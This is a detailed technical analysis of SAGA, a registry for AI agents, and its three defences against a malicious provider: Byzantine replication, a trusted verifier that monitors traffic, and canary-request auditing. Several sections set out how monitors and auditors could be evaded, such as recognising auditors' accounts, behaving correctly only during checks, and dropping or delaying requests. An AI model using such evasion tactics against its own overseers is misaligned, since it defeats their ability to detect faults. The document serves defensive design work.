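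Some systems offer a faster path for read-only requests, in which the replicas answer without first voting on the order of requests. Two matching answers are then too few. Suppose Bob asks for his agent's current policy just after changing it. S3 may not have received the change yet, and S4 may return the old policy on purpose, so Bob gets two matching answers that are both out of date. He needs three matching answers, a full quorum, because any three replicas include an honest one that took part in committing the change. Gnan and colleagues note that once a system offers this path, clients must wait for a full quorum on writes too.

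Alternatively, a single replica can deliver the answer with a quorum certificate, and Alice's agent checks the attached signatures. The provider should not put an ordinary web gateway in front of the replicas to collect the answers and forward one. Whoever controlled the gateway could change the answer, so the provider would again depend on one server.

The provider's signature on each agent's registration also needs protection from malicious replicas. If every controller replica held the complete signing key, a single malicious one could sign a false registration for Mallory's agent. To prevent this, either the replicas would need separate keys, with several of them signing each registration, or each would need to hold a share of one key that only a group of them can use. Laws and colleagues write that SAGA-BFT cryptographically binds the replicas' decisions and requires a quorum for each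 operation, but they don't specify what an agent has to verify.

The paper states that, within the limits f and g, SAGA-BFT is "provably secure against all classes of integrity and availability attacks". SAGA-BFT does not stop a replica from leaking the data it stores.

This exception matters because Bob's one-time keys are among the stored data. One malicious database replica could pass a key to Mallory's registered agent, and Bob's agent would accept it even though the replicas had never voted on the contact. Laws and colleagues classify this attack as forbidden contact, so replication alone does not prevent every attack in that category. Closing the gap would require changing SAGA's protocol. For example, Bob's agent could demand a certificate, signed by enough controller replicas, that names both the key and the agent allowed to use it.

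### How likely it is that more than f replicas are malicious

The 3f+1 argument is a mathematical proof, but the premise that at most f replicas are malicious is an assumption about people and computers. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, calculated how often it would fail. If an attacker compromises each of four replicas independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of two or more compromised replicas is

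1 − 0.99⁴ − 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ ≈ 0.06%.

On the same assumption, the chance of at least one malicious replica among three is about 3%, and one is enough to break Raft. Four replicas with Byzantine voting would therefore be about 50 times safer. SAGA-BFT has two groups, and both must stay within their limits, which roughly doubles the risk to 0.12%.

A fifth replica would make conflicting decisions much less likely, even though it is a waste in the usual theory, where tolerating two malicious replicas takes seven. With five replicas, each quorum has four members, and any two quorums share at least three. Conflicting decisions then require three malicious replicas, which has a probability of about 0.001%. In exchange, the chance that two replicas fail and stop the service rises from 0.06% to 0.10%. This could be a good tradeoff for an agent registry, since users can recover from a short outage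 much more easily than from forbidden contact.

All of these figures assume that the replicas fail independently, an assumption Frank and colleagues made to simplify the calculation. They argue that this assumption is often false because faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and a single attack can affect a whole class of machines, as often happens with security flaws in trusted hardware. If one administrator controls every replica and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing that administrator's password, the risk remains 1% however many replicas there are. If four replicas are otherwise independent, a shared flaw with a 0.1% chance of exposing all four at once raises the total risk from 0.06% to about 0.16%.

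The risk also grows over time. Suppose the 1% is a monthly figure and nobody notices the break-ins. After a year, each replica has about an 11% chance of being compromised, and the chance that at least two of the four are is nearly 7%. Because the correct replicas outvote a single compromised one, users see nothing wrong, and the attacker has time to compromise a second. An operator therefore has to look for compromised replicas and reinstall them, even while the service is giving correct answers.

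### Separate teams within one organisation

A company that runs a provider may not want to give outsiders control over some of its replicas. Lovejoy and colleagues argue that it could instead give each replica to a different internal team. Each team would have its own implementation of the software and its own way of operating it, and the replicas could run in several data centres in different regions. No small group of people would have access to all of them. As a warning against identical systems, they cite the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update to a security product disabled Windows computers around the world.

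If SAGA-BFT tolerates one faulty database replica and one faulty controller replica, four teams could each run one of each. A single corrupt team would then control one replica in each group, which is within both limits. But all four teams would report to the same management, so a court order or a dishonest executive could affect all of them.

Cloud companies count as insiders too, and protecting against a malicious one requires at least four clouds, regardless of how many replicas there are. Dividing 3f+1 replicas among three clouds always puts at least f+1 of them in one cloud, but the system can tolerate only f malicious replicas.

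Separate implementations are the most expensive part of this arrangement. Castro and Liskov list some cheaper options, such as generating different versions from the same code or buying operating systems from different vendors. Having several teams write the software independently is more thorough, but a 2020 commentary on Castro and Liskov's paper points out that developers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. Writing separate versions also conflicts with the advice from Laws and colleagues to reuse an established database, since running four copies of one database, such as BigchainDB, gives every server the same bugs.

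The Federal Reserve prototype did not test the idea, because it used a single codebase written in Go and ran all its servers in one region of Amazon's cloud. Even so, Lovejoy and colleagues found the system much more complex than one that tolerates only crashes, and they expected it to be hard to operate. They think the additional cost might be worthwhile for certain critical applications, but an operator that would have to hire four teams may well find it too high for protecting meeting requests.

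### Bugs and slow leaders

The proofs cover the protocol on paper, and programmers can make mistakes when they implement it. Laws and colleagues warn that such mistakes have caused the vulnerabilities these protocols are meant to prevent. The code that replaces a leader or changes the group is especially easy to get wrong. Castro and Liskov left leader replacement out of the software they tested in 1999, although they had proved the full protocol correct. When Gnan and colleagues let a system change its quorum rules while running, they found that a replica that checked an old decision against the new rules could reject a valid proof and stall the service, or accept an invalid proof.

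A bug in the provider's own logic is simpler and perhaps more likely. If the shared code applied the most general rule in Bob's policy instead of the most specific one, all four replicas would agree on the wrong budget. Taking more votes would not reveal the error, because no replica would deviate from the others.

Replicas can also be slow without being wrong. *Ambulance* (Giridharan, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports pauses of more than seven seconds in production systems, caused by problems such as overloaded disks and memory clean-up. A slow leader delays the whole system, so the other replicas usually replace it after a timeout. If the timeout is too short, they keep replacing healthy leaders, but if it is too long, the service stands idle whenever a leader fails. Operators tend to choose long timeouts, with defaults ranging from 2 seconds at the blockchain company Sei to 30 seconds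 in the Diem payment system.

A malicious leader can exploit this by always answering just before the timeout expires. PBFT keeps the same leader until the others replace it, so the delay could affect every request. Tendermint changes proposer with every block, which would limit the problem to about one block in four if one of four replicas is malicious. However, anyone can work out whose turn is next, so an outside attacker could flood each honest proposer with traffic when its turn comes. Operators can make this attack harder by hiding their replicas behind relay servers.

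Instead of waiting for a timeout, Ambulance has the other replicas race the leader. While the leader works on its proposal, each of them works on its own, using a procedure with more steps, so a healthy leader finishes first and its proposal wins. If the leader is slow, the others already have partly completed proposals and can finish one of them without starting again. In tests with slowdowns of one to two seconds, the longest delays were 1.6 to 3 times shorter than under a leading timeout-based protocol. Giridharan and colleagues write that a company already uses Ambulance in production.

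A malicious proposer that proposes its block on time can still choose which requests go into it and in what order. It can leave out Bob's update blocking Mallory's agent, though the next honest proposer will include it. It can also put a waiting request from Mallory's agent ahead of Bob's waiting update. Every honest replica will then process them in that order, and Mallory's agent will get one more key if Bob's old policy allowed the contact.

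## Monitoring the provider from the server side

Server-side monitoring leaves the ordinary Raft replicas in place. It should reveal within a fraction of a second that a malicious server has broken the provider's rules, but it doesn't prevent the breach. SAGA-MON, Laws and colleagues' monitored version of SAGA, adds a trusted program called the verifier, which compares requests from users and agents with the provider's responses and the contents of its database. The cloud operator runs the verifier separately from the provider's code.

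The provider's rules are few and simple, so the verifier can work out the right result of each operation and raise an alarm if the provider did something else. For example, if Bob blocks Mallory's agent and receives a confirmation, the stored policy must now contain the block. If Alice's agent obtains a one-time key, Bob's policy must have allowed the contact, and the database must hold one key fewer than before.

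### What the verifier reads

The verifier needs a complete record of the messages between the provider and its clients. TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, protects these messages, so the operator needs a way to read them. The operator can put a trusted proxy in front of the provider to decrypt, record and forward each request and response. Many web services already decrypt their traffic at such a point. Alternatively, the controller can give the verifier the temporary session keys that protect each connection, and the verifier can use them to decrypt a copy of the network traffic. If a malicious controller withheld or falsified a key, the verifier would find traffic it couldn't decrypt and treat this as a sign of compromise.

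Laws and colleagues suggest using the session keys when the operator cannot trust logs made inside the provider's containers. However, Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026) describe a common file format for such keys in *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS* and warn that the mechanism "MUST NOT be used in a production system". The document is informational but represents the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards. Anyone who holds the keys can read and alter messages on a live connection. A thief who obtains stored keys can also decrypt traffic recorded earlier, which TLS normally prevents. A proxy can also read and alter live messages, but it doesn't require the controller to export its keys, so it is probably the better choice for most operators.

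The verifier also needs accurate data from the database. In the design, it reads the files directly from the replicas' disks, because compromised database software could give false answers to queries. The prototype instead sent ordinary queries from an approved network address, so Laws and colleagues have not yet tested this part of the design. A malicious database could recognise that address and answer its queries correctly while deceiving the controller.

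An optional third record, of the traffic between the controller and the database, helps the operator find out which of the two is at fault and replace only the compromised part. Suppose Bob's block never reached the registry. The controller is at fault if it didn't forward the block. If it did forward it and the database confirmed the change, the database is at fault. After a forbidden contact, the verifier can look up which policy the database sent. A false policy points to the database, and a correct one points to the controller. The record can't show whether the protocol manager or the access control engine is at fault, because both run inside the controller.

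### How the verifier checks a request

Each request gets a unique identifier, which the database must store with the resulting change. Users don't have to do anything differently. When Alice's agent asks to contact Bob's and receives a key, the verifier proceeds as follows:

1. **Find the change.** It searches the database's log for a change with the same identifier. Any change it passes on the way has no request behind it, so the verifier flags that change as injected. If no match appears within a set time, W, it flags the request as suppressed.
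2. **Check the change.** The database must have removed exactly one of Bob's keys and reduced the budget of Alice's agent by one. For a registration, the stored record must match the request, and for an update, only the requested items may differ.
3. **Check the decision.** The verifier keeps its own copy of what the database should contain. It uses this copy to confirm that Bob's policy, the remaining budget and the supply of keys allowed the contact. If the provider refused a request, at least one of these must have ruled it out.
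4. **Advance the copy.** It applies the change to its own copy, so that it judges the next request against the new state.
5. **Find the culprit.** If a check failed and the optional record exists, the verifier uses it to identify the faulty component.

Laws and colleagues express these checks as two invariants, conditions that must always hold. Let aᵢ be the i-th action, consisting of a request req(aᵢ) and a response res(aᵢ). Let cᵢ be the resulting change and Dᵢ₋₁ the state of the database just before it. Δ\*(aᵢ) is the change the action should produce, and R\* gives the response the provider should return.

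- The change has the action's identifier and the right content: id(aᵢ) = id(cᵢ) and cᵢ = Δ\*(aᵢ), for every i.
- The response is right for the state at the time: res(aᵢ) = R\*(Dᵢ₋₁, req(aᵢ)), for every i.

A delayed change would break the first invariant even if nobody had done anything wrong, so the working version allows a time window W. Each recorded action must have exactly one correct change within W, which exposes suppressed requests. Each recorded change must also have exactly one action with the same identifier within W, which exposes injected changes. Taken literally, the first requirement would flag every refused request, since a refusal changes nothing in the database, but the algorithm looks for a change only after a success.

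### Simultaneous and unanswered requests

Laws and colleagues assume that both logs preserve order, so the verifier can go through them side by side. Such a comparison is harder when a provider handles many requests at once. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2017) studied a similar problem in *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web*: how a company can check from a record of requests and responses whether an untrusted server ran the right program. They point out that the number of valid responses can be immense, because each response depends on the order in which the server processed simultaneous requests.

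Suppose a request from Mallory's agent arrives five milliseconds before Bob's block, but the provider processes the block first and refuses the request. The provider has done nothing wrong, but a verifier that follows the order of arrival would treat Bob's policy as still allowing the contact and raise a false alarm, however long it waited. The verifier could avoid this by accepting any response that was correct at some moment between the request and the response. A malicious controller could then pick the order that suited Mallory, but only among requests that overlap in time.

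Tan and colleagues have the server supply a log of its operations, which the verifier doesn't trust. The verifier first checks that every request has exactly one response or an explanation of why there is none, such as a client that disconnected. It then builds a graph of which events must have preceded which, and rejects the log if the graph contains a loop.

SAGA-MON seems to lack this last check, because its verifier takes in only completed pairs of requests and responses. If a controller never answered Bob's update, the verifier would have no pair to examine. A missing confirmation is less dangerous than a false one because Bob would notice it, but the operator should still add the check.

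Monitoring also can't detect tampering that happened before monitoring began. The verifier takes its first copy of the registries from the database, so if someone has already removed Bob's block, it will treat the altered policy as correct. Users' signatures would expose a forged address or key in that first copy, but they don't cover the policy.

### How long to wait for a missing change

The window W has to be long enough for slow but honest changes to arrive. Laws and colleagues model the delay as log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows the usual bell curve. If F is the probability that a delay is at most W, the share of honest requests that cause a false alarm is

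FP(W) = 1 − F(W; μ, σ).

To keep this share at or below a target ε, the operator sets W = F⁻¹(1 − ε; μ, σ). The paper describes μ and σ as the mean and standard deviation of the delay itself, but the standard formula uses the mean and standard deviation of the delay's logarithm. With those values, W equals m × e^(zσ), where m is the median delay and a normally distributed variable has probability ε of being more than z standard deviations above its mean.

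Suppose the controller is on the US East Coast and the database on the West Coast, with a median delay of 70 ms and σ = 0.1. The median is realistic, since Microsoft reports median round trips of 70 to 74 ms between its East US and West US regions. For one false alarm in 1,000 requests, z is 3.09 and W is 70 × e^0.309, or about 95 ms. The table compares different targets for a provider with 10,000 successful requests a minute.

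| Target for false alarms | W | False alarms at 10,000 requests a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 ms | 10 a minute |
| 1 in 1 million | 113 ms | 14 a day |
| 1 in 5 billion | 131 ms | About 1 a year |

Even 14 false alarms a day would be too many if the operator replaced the suspect component after each one, as SAGA-MON's design intends. In the model, though, waiting another 18 ms would nearly eliminate them. The required wait, W, grows in proportion to the median, so a database in Japan, about 164 ms away by Microsoft's figures, would need a wait of about 264 ms to limit false alarms to one in a million.

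Laws and colleagues chose 100 ms for a link between the two US coasts and expected it to practically eliminate false alarms. With the numbers assumed here, 100 ms would produce almost two false alarms a minute, so the delays they fitted must have been shorter or steadier. They tested detection in containers on a single machine, which provides little evidence about false alarms on a real long-distance network.

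### Delays that the model misses

Real networks have more extreme delays than this model predicts. *Cloudy Forecast* (Hilyard, Cui and colleagues, 2023) measured round trips between virtual machines at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In a six-hour run, one machine at Amazon had a delay of 832.83 ms to all the others at once, including those in other regions. Under the model, the chance of such a delay is practically zero. At 10,000 requests a minute, a similar pause between the controller and the database would delay more than 100 requests at once, and the verifier would report all of them as suppressed.

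Lost packets could have a similar effect. *The Missing Dimensions in Geo-Distributed Database Evaluation* (2026) reports that packet loss at cloud providers is typically below 0.1% but rises to 1–2% under heavy load. A lost packet must be resent, which takes at least one more round trip and brings the total delay to about 140 ms in this example. If this happened to one request in 10,000, a window of 113 ms would produce one false alarm a minute instead of 14 a day.

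The typical delay also changes. Hilyard and colleagues saw the delay between Microsoft's eastern and western regions drop abruptly from about 52 to 49 ms, possibly because the traffic took another route. In the example above, a 3 ms rise in the median would almost quadruple the false alarms at W = 95 ms. *Aspen* (2026) reports route changes on six links between Google's North American regions within ten minutes, with delays clustering at two or more levels. A log-normal curve, which has only one peak, fits such data poorly. *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover* (2025) lists slower causes of change, including daily traffic cycles, maintenance and damaged submarine cables. An operator would therefore have to keep re-estimating μ and σ.

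Laws and colleagues call the log-normal model a standard choice and cite Vern Paxson. In *Empirically-Derived Analytic Models of Wide-Area TCP Connections* (1993), Paxson fitted models to 2.5 million connections from services such as email and file transfer, long before cloud databases existed. This is weak support for estimating one-in-a-million delays in a modern cloud.

It would be safer to choose W from the longest delays the operator has observed, perhaps a second or more. The verifier needs matching copies from only a majority of the database replicas, so a single slow replica needn't delay it. In one of Amazon's data centre zones, Hilyard and colleagues found that waiting for the faster two of three machines cut the 99.999th percentile delay from 490.72 to 0.85 ms. Waiting for a majority wouldn't help if the controller or the link to all the replicas were slow.

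A longer window W mainly delays the discovery of suppressed requests, because the verifier can check a change as soon as it arrives. But in the published algorithm, a request without a matching change also delays the checks on all later requests until W runs out. A malicious controller could therefore drop one request to delay the check on the next, by about a second if W is 1 second.

### Which attacks would leave a trace

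Laws and colleagues report that monitoring caught every attack in their detection test, which used only a malicious controller. The table applies SAGA-MON's rules to examples from all six attack categories, assuming the verifier's records are complete and truthful.

| Attack category | Example | What the verifier would find |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking access to the system | The protocol manager changes Alice's passphrase | A record that differs from her request |
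| Admitting users without an identity check | The protocol manager never calls the identity service | Probably nothing |
| Extracting private data | The protocol manager copies Alice's passphrase to a file | Nothing |
| Blocking revocation and updates | The database applies Bob's block to another agent | A change to the wrong record |
| Allowing forbidden contact | The access control engine approves Mallory's agent | A key released against Bob's policy |
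| Allowing forbidden contact | The database leaks Bob's one-time keys to an outsider | Nothing |
| Blocking permitted contact | The protocol manager counts one contact as five | A budget that fell by too much |

The entry for skipped identity checks is an inference from the design, because Laws and colleagues didn't include this attack in their detection test. Suppose Mallory sends a valid registration and the provider accepts it without contacting the identity service. Her request, the confirmation and the stored record all match. In Syros and colleagues' protocol, a user record contains only a passphrase hash and a certificate, so it doesn't show whether the check took place. The traffic that the verifier reads also doesn't include the provider's call to the identity service. Some identity services send part of their answer through the user's browser, so the client traffic might contain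 a clue in those cases.

An operator could close this gap by also recording the provider's traffic with the identity service. Alternatively, the database could store a signed confirmation from the service with each user's record, and the verifier would reject any registration without one. SAGA-MON would already catch a malicious database that invented a user without any request, because the new record would have no matching action.

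Leaked one-time keys are harder to deal with, because the theft and the later contact with Bob's agent both bypass the points the verifier monitors. SAGA-BFT has the same weakness, so replacing one defence with the other would not help.

### What happens after an alarm

Laws and colleagues expect the verifier to detect a sustained attack "before meaningful harm can be done". This is plausible for a suppressed update but less certain for forbidden contact, because the verifier checks a decision only after the provider has responded, and by then Mallory's agent already has the key.

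A warning that reached Bob's agent within a second might still arrive in time to stop it from disclosing his bank account number, because Mallory's agent first has to connect and Bob's agent has to write a reply. In the expense report task, the language models needed nearly 19 seconds in total over several messages. Laws and colleagues mention that users can pause their agents during repairs, but SAGA's protocol has no message that tells the agents to stop.

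The provider could also wait for the check before acting. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a prototype for the MySQL database that compares changes with a list declared in advance, before the database makes them permanent. A similar check could stop a malicious controller from storing a false policy, as long as the database itself worked correctly. For contact requests, the trusted proxy could hold back each key until the verifier approved its release. This would delay every new contact, and nobody could obtain a key while the verifier was down.

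An outside attacker could also exploit automatic repairs by flooding the link between the controller and the database, which could delay honest changes beyond W and make the operator repeatedly replace healthy components. The operator should look for a network fault before treating a burst of suppressed requests as an attack. Alarms about a wrong change or decision don't require this check, because a slow network doesn't alter the contents of a message.

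### What a majority of replicas can prove

The verifier accepts a log if a majority of the replicas agree on it, because that majority includes at least one honest replica as long as the attacker stays within the assumed limits. Laws and colleagues argue that Raft therefore provides one authoritative log for the controller and one for the database.

Raft's guarantees don't cover a malicious leader. Under Ongaro and Ousterhout's rules, a follower deletes any entry that conflicts with the leader's. A malicious leader can therefore send the same false change to all followers, and every replica will report it. Agreement among the replicas proves that they stored the change, but not that anyone requested it.

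This does little harm for the database, because the verifier compares the change with Bob's original request. The controller's log is a bigger problem, because the formal analysis takes its list of requests from the entries that the controller's replicas have committed. If a malicious leader discarded Bob's update before it entered that log, the update would be missing from both logs and both invariants would still hold. To catch this, the verifier must take its list from the proxy or the captured network traffic, as the general description of SAGA-MON proposes.

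A trustworthy record of client traffic therefore matters more than a trustworthy view of the disks. Suppose most database replicas are malicious and return a correct copy of the registries, including Bob's block, to the verifier, but omit the block when the controller queries them. The provider then releases a key to Mallory's agent. The verifier sees the key in the traffic, checks its release against the policy and raises an alarm.

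Monitoring is possible even without the disks. *Making Transaction Isolation Checking Practical* (2026) describes a checker that tests a database using only the requests it receives and the responses it gives. Laws and colleagues suggest a similar fallback, in which the verifier starts from a copy that a majority of replicas agree on and reconstructs all later states from network traffic. Such a verifier would discover a suppressed block only when Mallory's agent next obtained a key, whereas one that reads the disks would discover it within W.

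### When the insider works for the cloud operator

SAGA-MON trusts the cloud operator to run the verifier and collect its records honestly, even though the operator's own staff may be insiders. This trust is reasonable if the insider is an engineer at a provider that rents its servers from another company, because the engineer can change the controller's code but can't tamper with the verifier. An employee of the cloud company may be able to do both.

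Someone who controls the verifier can turn off the alarms, and someone who controls the proxy can leave a request out of the record or change it before it reaches the verifier. Users would not notice in either case, because SAGA-MON gives them no proof that the verifier is running or of what it has found.

The extra layer still helps if the attacker has to break into it separately. Suppose an attacker compromises each machine independently with a probability of 1%. The chance of at least one malicious server among three controller and three database replicas is about 6%. The chance that this happens and the verifier or the proxy is also malicious is about 0.12%, roughly the same as the chance that SAGA-BFT exceeds its limits. The two figures describe different failures, however, because in the remaining cases SAGA-BFT prevents the false decision, while SAGA-MON only reports it. The assumption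 of independence is also doubtful when one operator manages all the machines.

The cloud company could help by giving the verifier and the proxy to a team without access to the provider's servers. A provider that owns its data centre would need the same separation within its own staff. But both teams would still report to the same management, as with separate teams for SAGA-BFT.

Tan and colleagues avoid trusting the cloud by placing the recorder at the customer's network border. A company could do this with a private agent registry if all its agents contacted the provider through that border. This would not work for a public provider, whose users connect from many networks. Alice's employer could record her agent's request and the refusal, but it couldn't tell whether the refusal was correct without seeing the policy that Bob sent from another network. Outsiders would need other evidence,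 such as logs signed by the provider.

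## Auditing the provider from the client side

Client-side auditing doesn't depend on trust in the cloud operator, because users test the provider through its normal interface. In SAGA-AUD, Laws and colleagues' audited version of SAGA, an auditor is an ordinary user who sends the provider test requests with known answers, called canary actions. A wrong answer suggests the provider has broken its rules.

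The idea is older than agent registries. *Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) describes it as an established technique in projects that divide a computation among many untrusted computers. The coordinator hands out some tasks it has already solved, so it can catch computers that return wrong results for them. In SAGA-AUD, many users instead test one central server. This makes cheating easier, because the server sees everybody's requests and can look for the ones that seem like tests.

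### The four canary actions

In each audit cycle, the auditor runs four checks:

1. Register a new user with invalid credentials. The provider should refuse, and if it doesn't, it has failed to verify the user's identity.
2. Register an agent, revoke it and then try to reach it. The provider should no longer give access to it.
3. Register two agents whose policies forbid them to contact each other, and have one request access to the other. The provider should refuse.
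4. Register two agents whose policies allow contact, and make the same request. The provider should release a one-time key.

The auditor can start a cycle by hand, run it on a schedule or set conditions that trigger it. Either one person or a group can do this.

The first check lets the auditor notice a skipped identity check, because the credentials were false from the start. SAGA-MON would probably miss it.

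The auditor tests less for other attacks. It tests only once whether a legitimate user can join, by registering before the first cycle. SAGA allows one account per person, so the same auditor can't repeat this test, and a provider that began to corrupt registrations a week later would pass. None of the checks can reveal data theft, since copying a passphrase doesn't change any of the provider's answers.

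The checks are also coarse. If the provider counts one permitted contact as five, the auditor's agent still gets its key and the fourth check passes. To find the error, an auditor would have to keep requesting contacts and see that the budget ran out too early. Laws and colleagues mention that auditors could add finer checks of this sort, but their analysis uses only the basic four.

An auditor can't tell from a failed check whether the controller or the database is at fault. A permitted contact may also fail because a server has crashed, so the auditor should repeat that check before raising an alarm. Auditors can't replace a compromised server themselves, so they have to persuade the operator to do it.

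### How long detection takes

Laws and colleagues describe the audit with four quantities. The auditor performs m checks per cycle and starts a new cycle every δ seconds. The provider attacks a given check with probability α, and the check exposes such an attack with probability q.

A single check therefore catches the provider with probability αq. If the checks are independent, all m of them miss with probability (1 − αq)ᵐ, so the chance of a detection in any one cycle is

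s = 1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ.

The first detection falls in cycle c if the previous c − 1 cycles all missed, which has probability (1 − s)ᶜ⁻¹ × s. This is a geometric distribution, and its average is 1/s cycles. Since each cycle lasts δ seconds, the expected time to detection is

E[TTD] = δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ).

The paper's settings are m = 4, δ = 15 seconds and q = 1. If the provider attacks 30% of requests, s is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76, and detection takes about 20 seconds on average. If it attacks 1%, s falls to about 0.039 and the average rises to 381 seconds, more than six minutes.

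| Share of requests attacked (α) | Average time to detection, four useful checks | Average time to detection, one useful check | Chance of escaping four useful checks for 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 0.3% |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 2.5 minutes | 19% |
| 1% | 6.3 minutes | 25 minutes | 85% |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 4.2 hours | 98% |

The column for one useful check matters because each canary action tests for a different kind of attack. A provider that ignores revocations but otherwise behaves correctly will always pass the other three checks, so m is effectively 1 and the auditor needs two and a half to four times as long.

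Detection can also take longer than the average. Against a provider that attacks 1% of requests, an auditor with four useful checks would need nearly 29 minutes to be 99% sure of detecting at least one attack.

### How much an attacker can get away with

An attacker who knows the audit settings can work backwards from them. In T seconds, the auditor performs about mT/δ checks, and all of them miss with probability (1 − αq)^(mT/δ). If the attacker accepts a risk ε of being caught, this probability must be at least 1 − ε, which gives

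α ≤ (1 − (1 − ε)^(δ/(mT))) / q.

An attacker who wants a 90% chance of staying undetected for 60 seconds has to get past 16 checks. The attacker can therefore corrupt at most 1 − 0.9^(1/16), or about 0.7%, of requests.

Laws and colleagues present this as a severe restriction because α has to be close to zero. It severely restricts an attacker who wants to disrupt the whole service, but Mallory needs to corrupt only one request. If the provider handles 10,000 requests a minute, 0.7% is still about 66 corrupted requests in that minute.

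The auditor can respond by shortening the cycle. To catch the attacker within T seconds with probability 1 − ε, where ε is now the risk of missing the attack, the auditor needs

δ ≤ mT × log(1 − αq) / log ε.

To have a 99% chance of detecting an attack within a minute, the auditor must run all four checks about every 18 seconds if the provider attacks 30% of requests, and every half second if it attacks 1%. If detection can take up to an hour, running them every 31 seconds is enough even at 1%.

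### The detection experiment

Laws and colleagues evaluated auditing and monitoring together against a malicious controller. For 60 seconds, the controller attacked all users and agents, altering or suppressing each message it handled with probability α = 0.3. It used attacks suited to the type of request. The researchers switched off the automatic replacement of compromised components so that the attacks continued after the first alarm.

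They left out attacks on identity checks, so only three of the four canary actions could find anything. They also left out attacks by a malicious database.

In measurements with a window of W = 100 ms, the verifier detected every injected attack after a short delay. Some attacks set off several alarms because a false record can cause later mismatches, so the researchers counted each attack once.

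The auditing results in their graph are a calculation. With three useful checks every 15 seconds, the expected number of detections after T seconds is

E[D_T] ≈ ⌊3T/15⌋ × 0.3 = ⌊T/5⌋ × 0.3,

where the brackets mean rounding down. After a minute this comes to 3.6 detections. The paper's text states that the detections from auditing match the expected count, but the graph's caption describes the auditing curve as the expected count itself, and the text gives no separate tally of observed detections. The experiment is therefore evidence that monitoring works against this controller, while for auditing it mostly restates the formula.

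The high attack rate also makes auditing look more effective than it would be against a rarer attack. At α = 0.3, the chance of at least one detection within the minute is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99%. At α = 0.01, it would be only 11%. A verifier that inspects every request doesn't depend on chance in this way. Corrupting 30% of requests would also probably draw complaints from users without any audit.

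### Can the provider recognise an auditor?

The formulas hold only if the provider treats the auditor's requests like everyone else's. Laws and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell auditors from ordinary users, and they acknowledge that if it could, it could behave correctly during audits and cheat the rest of the time.

Central services have done something like this before. Fortune (2017) reported that Uber used a program called Greyball to tag people it suspected of being law enforcement officers or regulators. When a tagged officer tried to call a car, the app could show nonexistent "ghost cars" or no cars at all.

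Japanese regulators tested Meta by searching its public Ad Library for scam advertisements, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025). Meta learned which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find these advertisements. Staff then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, so the results looked cleaner to regulators. Meta denies that this was misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. The tactic didn't require Meta to identify individual testers, and a malicious SAGA provider could use it too, since the four canary actions are public. The provider could answer correctly whenever a user registers two agents and immediately has one contact the other.

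SAGA's rules also make auditors easier to identify. An auditor who follows the published cycle registers five new agents every 15 seconds, or 28,800 a day. Syros and colleagues treat registration as a one-time step for each agent, and it takes their provider about 213 ms, compared with 1.5 ms for a contact request. A provider could find the auditors by sorting its users by number of agents.

The auditor can't easily spread these agents over several identities. Every account requires a different verified human, so ten auditing accounts need ten willing people. Each agent's identifier contains its owner's email address, so the provider can easily link all of an auditor's test agents. Test agents that run on one person's computer will also share a registered device and IP address.

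### Hiding the audit

As countermeasures, Laws and colleagues propose that auditors use the same software and public interfaces as other users, avoid special credentials, and match the usual types of IP address, encryption settings and request headers. They also propose that auditors imitate the timing and variety of real use, blend into a large pool of similar users, and randomise when they audit and what they test.

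Auditing at random times takes little effort and is clearly worthwhile. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates a company that learns which reporting periods a regulator will audit, reports honestly in those and distorts its figures in the others. A provider could exploit a fixed 15-second cycle in the same way. Random timing prevents this as long as nothing in the requests identifies the auditor.

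Technical disguise is difficult. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web-browsing AI agents to test sites that recorded network, request and browser data. They could distinguish every agent from human visitors and from the other agents, and the agents' stealth features often made them easier to detect. But those agents were trying to pass for people, while a SAGA auditor only has to look like another SAGA client. Running the standard client unmodified would probably hide the auditor's software well enough, but it would not hide which account the auditor uses.

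Realistic behaviour conflicts with fast detection. Four checks every 15 seconds are 23,040 a day. If each volunteer could run only one check a day without looking unusual, that rate would require 23,040 volunteers, each with a verified identity. With 1,000 volunteers, the provider would receive a check about every 86 seconds. Even if every check were useful, the average time to catch a provider that attacks 1% of requests would rise from six minutes to 2.4 hours.

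*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives a very similar formula for auditing machine learning models that includes the risk of the provider recognising a check. Applying this to SAGA-AUD replaces αq with αqr, where r is the probability that the provider fails to recognise a check. If r is 10% and the provider attacks 30% of the requests it believes are genuine, the average time to detection rises from 20 to 131 seconds.

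Even this is optimistic for SAGA, because it assumes that the provider guesses anew at every check. Once the provider has identified an auditor's account, it can answer all later checks from that account correctly, and the auditor will never catch it.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding which answers the auditor checks. The company first labels a large set of examples with its model. The auditor then reads a small sample through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which entries the auditor reads. To cheat reliably, the company has to falsify answers across the whole set, which makes the cheating easier to detect. This works for a model whose answers can be prepared in advance, but a SAGA provider has to act on each contact request as it arrives. A correct table of decisions also wouldn't prove that the provider released its keys accordingly.

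Clients may disguise audits best by using real accounts. Bob could block Alice's calendar agent for a few minutes while she checks that the provider refuses it, then unblock it. Both have long-standing accounts and agents they use for other things, so the block would look to the provider like an ordinary change of policy. Such checks would be too rare for detection within seconds, but a provider would find them much harder to recognise than 28,800 new agents a day.

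### The provider that cheats one person

Even if the provider couldn't tell auditors' checks from ordinary requests, it could still cheat a single chosen victim. It only has to recognise Bob, whose agent is named in every request to contact it. If the provider answers everyone else correctly, the probability α that it attacks an auditor's check is zero. Then s is also zero, and the expected time to detection, δ/s, is infinite, however short the cycles are and however many checks the auditors make.

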